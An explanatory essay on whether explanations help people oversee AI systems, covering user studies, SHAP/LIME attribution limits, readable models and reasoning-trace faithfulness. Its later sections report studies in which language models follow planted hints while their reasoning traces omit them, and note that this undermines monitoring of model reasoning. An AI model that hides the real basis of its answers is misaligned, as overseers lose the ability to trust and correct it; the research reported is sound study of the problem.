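An interpretable model seems like the best case for catching errors, because people can check each prediction against the model's rule. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model added up either two weighted facts about each apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. Every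 version gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They were also more confident in its predictions than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely.

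The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad estimate. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, its estimate was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model made better estimates than people with it.

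Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd floor plan. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and again the difference essentially disappeared. But even then, seeing the weights did not help people catch the error.

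Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the trap by reading the weights and realising that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. People found the asthma rule in a similar way, when they had time to study a whole model. The participants saw the same weights as the researchers but had to price one apartment after another, and seeing the weights didn't help them. They were laypeople using one simple model, so a trained valuer might have done better.

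### Explanations that persuade

Many early studies reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing. The AI was right 87.0% of the time, and people who saw its advice with explanations were right 74.6% of the time. Anything that made them accept more of the advice would have raised their score, and accepting all of it would have raised it to 87.0%.

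Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right.

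On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. Those who also saw explanations were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions. In DARPA's user studies, by contrast, explanations had been more helpful when the AI was wrong. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a plausible argument for every option, so participants who got bad advice also got a well-made case for it.

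The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned from such obvious errors to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which gave reasons for the two leading answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People who suspect that advice is wrong still have to find the right answer, so the formula includes k as well as b.

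### Clinicians and a biased model

Experts might be harder to mislead than online volunteers. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with advice from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

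The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the table shows how their accuracy changed with each kind of advice.

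| Change in accuracy, percentage points | No heatmaps | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have made no difference or prevented up to about two-thirds of the loss, but they are very unlikely to have prevented all of it. To benefit, a clinician had to realise that a highlight over bone meant the model was basing its diagnosis on age, and then discard that diagnosis.

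Later medical studies have mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but explanations added no significant improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations significantly raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% with AI advice alone to 82.7%, although 20 of them got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so even the dermatologists' gain may have come from accepting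 more good advice and not from catching bad advice.

Language models can give reasons in ordinary medical prose, which doctors may find easier to assess than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists twenty cases each. Some radiologists worked without AI, some saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with little or no explanation, and some saw its reasoning step by step. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

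Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data on errors give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the steps and 30.6% if they saw the plain answer. The model was also right more often when it reasoned in steps (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better advice.

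The researchers tried to allow for this. One analysis adjusted for whether the model was right and still found an advantage for the step-by-step format. Another included only cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong and found no significant advantage, but it excluded the cases where the AI's help mattered most. The reasoning probably helped radiologists use good advice. Each of these formats had only four or five wrong diagnoses, too few to show much about whether the reasoning also helped radiologists reject bad advice.

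### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Explanations made no significant difference to the result.

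Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People judging hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule a machine.

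Organisations are most likely to automate a decision when the system outperforms their staff. On this evidence, staff who review such a system case by case will tend to lower its average accuracy, with or without explanations. Their review might still be worthwhile if it stops the few errors that do serious harm, a benefit that average accuracy would not show.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments and reached a more hopeful view. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Without this feedback, people working with an AI that gave explanations performed 0.31 worse than the better of person and AI alone. With feedback, they performed 0.30 better, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback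 made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Perhaps people need to see how cases turn out before they can learn which explanations accompany bad advice.

None of these experiments varied feedback at random, so participants in the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence score still didn't help them. People also get little feedback on many real decisions. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

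Experiments that measure appropriate reliance directly give no clearer an answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 that tested explanations and other ways of improving it. Researchers reported improvement in seven, harm in five, and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it costs more effort than it seems to be worth. A simple version of this trade-off assumes that a right answer is worth V, that checking costs c, and that a check always finds and fixes an error. Accepting the advice unchecked is worth pV on average, and checking is worth V − c. Checking therefore pays only if

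c < (1 − p)V

If a right answer is worth £1 and the system is right 90% of the time, a check is worth up to 10p of effort. If the system is right 99% of the time, the limit is 1p. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate system, unless its errors have serious consequences. An explanation can reduce the effort of checking, but only if people can assess it faster than they can solve the original problem. The written arguments for Bansal and colleagues' logic questions probably did not help in this way, because following an argument takes about as much effort as answering the question.

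Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to find the exits of mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers on easy mazes, but they did reduce it on harder ones, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right, which suggests that overreliance is partly a choice that employers can influence.

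Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through and highlights the route. Anyone can trace the route, and if it crosses no walls, the answer is right. The explanation does not have to reflect how the AI found the route. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. If the highlighted route hits a wall, the AI's answer could still be right, because another route may exist.

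Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In the five where they did, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, so the pattern supports their theory but is not an independent test of it.

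If Fok and Weld are right, explanations can do little to help people check many of the decisions they worry about most. A list of the factors behind a decision does not let anyone verify that a loan applicant would have defaulted or that a defendant will reoffend. However, Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or judge whether it will work elsewhere.

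Answers to factual questions are easier to verify, because a system can show its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

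Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, so they told them apart fairly well. The type of explanation made no significant difference. However, people checked less when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people apparently treated the explanation as a summary and did not read further. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if a summary misrepresented its source.

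Convenience probably helped, since only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues did not test a group without access to the documents, so they could not measure how many errors the evidence itself prevented. They also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, which people checking claims online cannot assume.

### Making people think first

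A system can also make people think before they accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" methods, including one that made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these methods made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. Miller (2023) adds in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that overall performance did not change significantly, and that people liked the most effective methods least.

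The formula shows how the two effects can cancel out. If a forced pause cut acceptance of wrong advice from 70% to 50% in the earlier example, accuracy would rise by 1.2 percentage points. That gain would disappear if the pause also cut acceptance of right advice from 95% to about 88%. An organisation might still prefer the pause if the system's errors were much more harmful than the person's.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to avoid this drawback by intervening only when a user's trust was unusually high or low. When trust was high, the system showed reasons why its advice might be wrong, and when trust was low, it showed reasons in support. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Pauses when trust was high also reduced overreliance. But the method depended on people rating their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict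 these ratings well from behaviour alone, and few workplaces would ask for a rating after every decision.

Miller suggests removing the recommendation. In his proposal, which he calls evaluative AI, people put forward their own options and the system gives evidence for and against each one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it, and could then ask the same about heart failure. The doctor has no machine answer to accept too readily and chooses which possibilities to explore.

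Miller's proposal has not been tested directly, and experiments on partial versions of it are discouraging. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from highlighting evidence for two answers instead of one, although it seemed to do less harm when the AI was wrong. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, some radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they still chose it between 63% and 80% of the time, about two and a half times as often as radiologists who saw a single diagnosis. However, both designs told people which answer the AI preferred, which Miller's proposal would not do.

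Miller intends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. It would not help a platform that removes millions of posts, because it leaves each decision to a person.

### People who rarely intervene

In most of these experiments, people answered every case, and bad advice was common. For example, Bansal and colleagues' AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews. Someone overseeing a reliable autonomous system may see hundreds of sound decisions before a bad one, and does not have to respond to any of them. The experiments may therefore overestimate how alert that person would be.

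One reason is automation bias, the tendency to assume that an output is right because a machine produced it. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine has not reported. It may get worse as people get used to a system that is nearly always right. The testers of Claude Code, for example, stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

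Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explained why better machines can make this problem harder to fix. Engineers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it.

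Operators who seldom intervene also lose their skill and their sense of the current situation. Bainbridge observed that operators of industrial plants sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person cannot properly check them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

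An explanation might make that last judgement easier, but only for someone who is paying attention and knows the work. In the earlier example, the person corrected 18 of every 100 errors. Suppose that years of rarely intervening raised acceptance of wrong advice from 70% to 85% and halved the person's chance of finding the right answer after rejecting it, from 0.6 to 0.3. The person would then correct between four and five errors. An explanation that brought acceptance back to 70% would raise this only to nine, because the person would still lack the skill to correct most of the errors they noticed. Laws that require human oversight tend to assume that the overseer is still attentive and skilled.

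None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure a loss of skill. Participants who judged reviews for Bansal and colleagues took 13 minutes on average. Explanations might slow the loss if they teach people what to look for, which would fit Berger and colleagues' results on feedback. But people would have to study the explanations regularly, including when nothing seemed wrong.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators if that was impractical. A lender could similarly have its staff decide a random sample of applications before they see the system's answers. This would keep their skills in use and show where they and the system disagree, but it would use up some of the labour that the system was supposed to save. Bainbridge expected the most successful automation, which needs human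 help least often, to require the greatest investment in training.

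## Do explanations report what the system actually did?

An untrue explanation can mislead even an attentive and skilled overseer. The experiments on catching errors rarely tested whether explanations were true, and some, such as the one with logic questions, used explanations unrelated to how the AI worked. That does no harm when people can check the answer directly, as with a route through a maze. But an overseer who wants to know what a decision was based on needs a true account, because a false one can lead them to fix the wrong thing or trust the system when they shouldn't.

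An explanation's faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of why a neural network produced an answer. Researchers often test an explanation by checking its predictions. If a missed payment caused a refusal, for example, the system should approve the same application with the missed payment removed.

### How LIME and SHAP score a decision

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a system's decisions without examining its internal workings. It explains a single refused loan as follows.

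1. It makes many altered copies of the application, each with some details changed or removed.
2. It runs the copies through the system and records the answers.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the answers.

LIME's explanation is the set of weights in the sum. These weights describe the system's behaviour only for cases similar to this applicant's, and they depend on how LIME alters the copies and how it measures their similarity to the original.

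SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The members are the features of the application, and the winnings are the difference between the system's output for this applicant and its output for a baseline, such as an average applicant. SHAP starts from the baseline, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the output. A feature's score is its average effect over all possible orders:

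φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features, and S is a set of features that does not include feature i. v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Twenty features give more than a million sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that two runs with different random seeds can then produce different "important" features for the same decision.

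### Two lenders with the same explanation

Suppose two lenders look only at whether an applicant has missed a payment and whether they have been in their job for less than a year. The strict lender refuses anyone with either problem, while the lenient lender refuses only people with both. Both lenders refuse an applicant who has both problems.

To calculate SHAP scores, count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and use an applicant with neither problem as the baseline.

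| Order in which SHAP adds the problems | Lenient: missed payment | Lenient: new job | Strict: missed payment | Strict: new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then new job | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New job, then missed payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores are identical, but without the missed payment the lenient lender would approve the applicant and the strict lender would still refuse. The scores correctly divide responsibility for the refusal between the two problems, but an overseer who sees 0.5 beside "missed payment" cannot tell whether removing it would change the decision.

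LIME can do a little better here, but only if it weights the four possible applicants unequally. With equal weights, its weighted sum also assigns 0.5 to each problem for both lenders. If the original applicant instead gets a weight of 1, each copy with one problem removed gets ½, and the copy with neither problem gets ¼, each problem scores about 0.67 with the lenient lender and 0.33 with the strict one. The exact scores depend on the weights, and nobody could tell from a score of 0.33 that removing one problem would not change the strict lender's decision.

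The overseer could settle the matter by resubmitting the application twice, each time with one problem removed.

### A limit on what scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a similar weakness affects all methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

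Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's risk score, and tries to work this out from the explanation. Call the chance of recognising a model in which the risk rises the sensitivity, and the chance of recognising one in which it falls the specificity, both for the least favourable models. Whatever rule the overseer uses to read the explanation,

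sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the explanation already achieves 1.

The proof constructs two models that do opposite things near this applicant, then adjusts their behaviour further away until income receives the same score in both. This is possible because the score also reflects the baseline cases, which may be nothing like the applicant. The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, so it does not strictly apply to the two lenders. It also assumes a type of model flexible enough to take these shapes, as most neural networks are.

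The conflict can arise even in a model with a single input x and the output x² − x. If x averages 0 across the baseline cases and x² averages 0.6, the average output is 0.6. At x = 1 the output is 0, so SHAP gives x a score of −0.6. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, but a reader who saw the negative score would probably conclude that raising x lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of models like this one, with the size of the first term chosen at random, and proved that the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

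The theorem is about the least favourable models, so ordinary ones might be easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and checked whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case could do better on simple tables of data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. However, the image tests scored individual pixels, while people usually read a heatmap by region.

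Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers drew this kind of conclusion. The researchers took a score near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The theorem does not support that inference.

Most scoring methods do work for linear models, and a model's gradient (the rate at which its output changes with each input) correctly describes the effect of very small changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs. For the two lenders this takes two queries, but a model with hundreds of features needs far more, and someone has to choose which changes to try.

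Martens and colleagues add that people who ask for an explanation of a system often want an explanation of the world. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a different question from "Why am I not creditworthy?" A model may rely on something that predicts default without causing it, so a faithful answer to the first question may be a poor answer to the second. They also warn that explanations can be made to mislead.

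### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether the heatmaps used to explain image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. If a heatmap depends on what the network learned, it should change as the weights are replaced. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which removed any meaningful link between image and label, and compared the heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

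Some methods passed, including plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Others, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same heatmap for a scrambled network as for a working one. Their heatmaps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without a trained network.

Later work found weaknesses in the test but did not show that the methods were faithful. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of images. If a picture contains only a bird, almost any heatmap will highlight the bird, whatever the network has learned. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative heatmaps can score very well on the test, and that scrambling the later layers leaves much of the earlier processing in place, so even a good heatmap should not change completely. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness,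 while failing is more informative if the images allow different networks to rely on different things.

In later experiments, Adebayo and colleagues found that even a heatmap that passes the test may not help a reader spot a misleading cue that nobody suspects.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a more radical conclusion in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which urges developers to build readable models from the start. An explanation that always agreed with the original model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. A separate, simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it disagrees with the model in one out of ten cases, an overseer who sees only the explanation does not know which ones.

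An explanation can match every decision a system makes and still use different inputs, so matching decisions do not show that it reports what the system did. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use age in a way the simple model could not represent, which would make race appear to matter even if COMPAS ignored it. Outsiders could not settle the question because the formula was secret.

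Rudin also showed two heatmaps of the same photo of a dog. One was meant to show the evidence that the dog was a Siberian husky, and the other the evidence that it was a flute. The two heatmaps looked much the same. Such a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them.

Many developers accept these problems because they believe a readable model would be less accurate. Rudin denies this for data with meaningful features, such as age, income or test results. One piece of evidence is a rule that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS did on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who

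- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences,

and no arrest for everyone else.

Rudin argues more generally that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. A readable model also helps its developers find and correct errors in the data, which can make the final version more accurate. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model fits this argument, but in the 1990s, when readable methods were cruder, the neural network was clearly more accurate. How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model depends partly on how much effort researchers have put into readable methods.

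Critics have pointed out that images, sound and free text have no ready-made features like "age", and that deep networks do best on them largely because they construct their own features. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify an answer by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples ("this looks like that"). A person can see which examples the classifier used, but a deep network still computes the resemblance, so part of the process stays opaque.

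In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues tested whether readable models are easier for people to understand, using models for two public policy problems and tasks such as anticipating a model's output. People understood the opaque models about as well as the readable ones. Bell and colleagues also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Their result does not undermine Rudin's point about faithfulness, because a person who misreads the rule a model actually uses can reread it, and someone else can check the reading.

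Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong somewhere is also too broad, since it assumes that every explanation is meant to summarise the whole model. The explanation "You would have been approved if your income had been $200 higher" makes a claim about only one case. Anyone with access to the system can check it by rerunning the application with the higher income. It may be true and still leave out a lot, including other changes that would have led to approval.

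Rudin's position is strong for a lender with a table of applicants' records. The lender's developers should at least try to build a readable model and measure how much accuracy they would lose by using it before they choose an opaque one. Developers of a coding agent don't have that option, because nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

### Reasoning traces

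Many language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer or act. Unlike the Replit agent's remark about panicking, the trace can therefore influence the answer or action. But it may leave out the reasons that led the model to its answer, or include steps that had no effect on the result.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations leave out reasons for their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned the cues in their explanations and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

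Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which, unlike the earlier models, had been trained to reason at length. The researchers inserted a hint into a question, such as a professor's opinion or hidden data containing the answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint.

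| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Hints of the kind that offered improperly obtained answers | 41% | 19% |

Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems at first increased how often the traces mentioned the hint, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

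Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, yet in most of the settings the hint appeared in their reasoning traces in fewer than 2% of cases. In one example, the question was which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The trace was a long argument for fish that left out the hint. A reviewer with no medical knowledge might find this more convincing than a bare answer.

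### Newer models and disputed scores

Measurements from 2026 are generally higher but also show how uncertain such figures are. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve models with downloadable weights 498 questions, adding six kinds of hint to them. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

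| Model | Hint acknowledged, by the second procedure | Hint acknowledged, by Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
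| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude's judgements gave DeepSeek-R1 a score of 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model may explain the gap. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge how far to trust R1's traces.

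How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Cornish and Rogers found an even larger contrast on 445 logic puzzles in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. R1 acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases, but helpful ones in fewer than 2%. This pattern is better than the reverse for an overseer looking for errors, although a system that gets the right answer from a source it should not have used is still acting improperly.

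Many users see only the final answer, which is much less informative than the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases from twelve models. The hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, and in neither the trace nor the answer in 11.8%. Someone reading only the answer would therefore have learned of the hint in about a third of cases.

All these studies plant a hint so that the researchers know what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without one, using 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Leading models sometimes changed the facts or their method between the two questions, in ways that supported an answer they seemed to have settled on in advance. Each trace might look sound until someone compares it with the other.

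### Does the written reasoning do any work?

A trace can also mention everything relevant and have no effect on the answer. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested this on eleven leading models by corrupting a step of the reasoning, such as by changing a sum or reversing a logical claim. In roughly a fifth of trials the answer stayed the same, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. In those cases, an overseer would have learned nothing about the answer by checking the trace for mistakes.

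Reasoning traces seem to be more reliable on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot do the task without it. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper needs the intermediate results, so the paper shows how they got the answer, but if they write out steps for 7 × 8, they may be adding them afterward for show. Anthropic acknowledges that its quiz questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, so its low faithfulness figures may not apply to an agent working for hours on a difficult program. But the same agent makes many easy decisions, such as whether to delete a file, and some of those are dangerous. As models improve, they may be able to do more without written reasoning.

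An overseer cannot assume that a correct answer came with faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correctness and faithfulness across models and datasets. Models did tend to be less certain about answers that did not follow faithfully from their reasoning, which might help overseers choose which traces to examine more closely.

There is no agreed way to use these results to judge a particular system. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, released with the model in September 2025, stated that good methods were lacking for deciding "when and how much to trust" someone or something that monitors a model's reasoning.

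### Reading a model's internal activity

Another approach examines the calculations inside the model instead of its text. As a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find patterns in these numbers, called features, that correspond to recognisable concepts, and to trace how some features influence others. They can also strengthen or suppress a feature and watch what changes, which gives them evidence about causes that a trace alone cannot provide.

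*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's faults. In one example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers could follow the activity from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature and then to "Austin". This is evidence that the model worked out the state on the way to the answer, whether or not it wrote that step down.

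Amodei also makes the adoption argument, writing that AI is absent from many financial and safety-critical settings because people cannot set firm limits on its behaviour, and that better interpretability would help them do so. He offers no data for this, and his company, Anthropic, hopes to gain a commercial advantage from explaining its models' decisions. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but expected interpretability to take five to ten years to become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models. At the time, researchers had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts.

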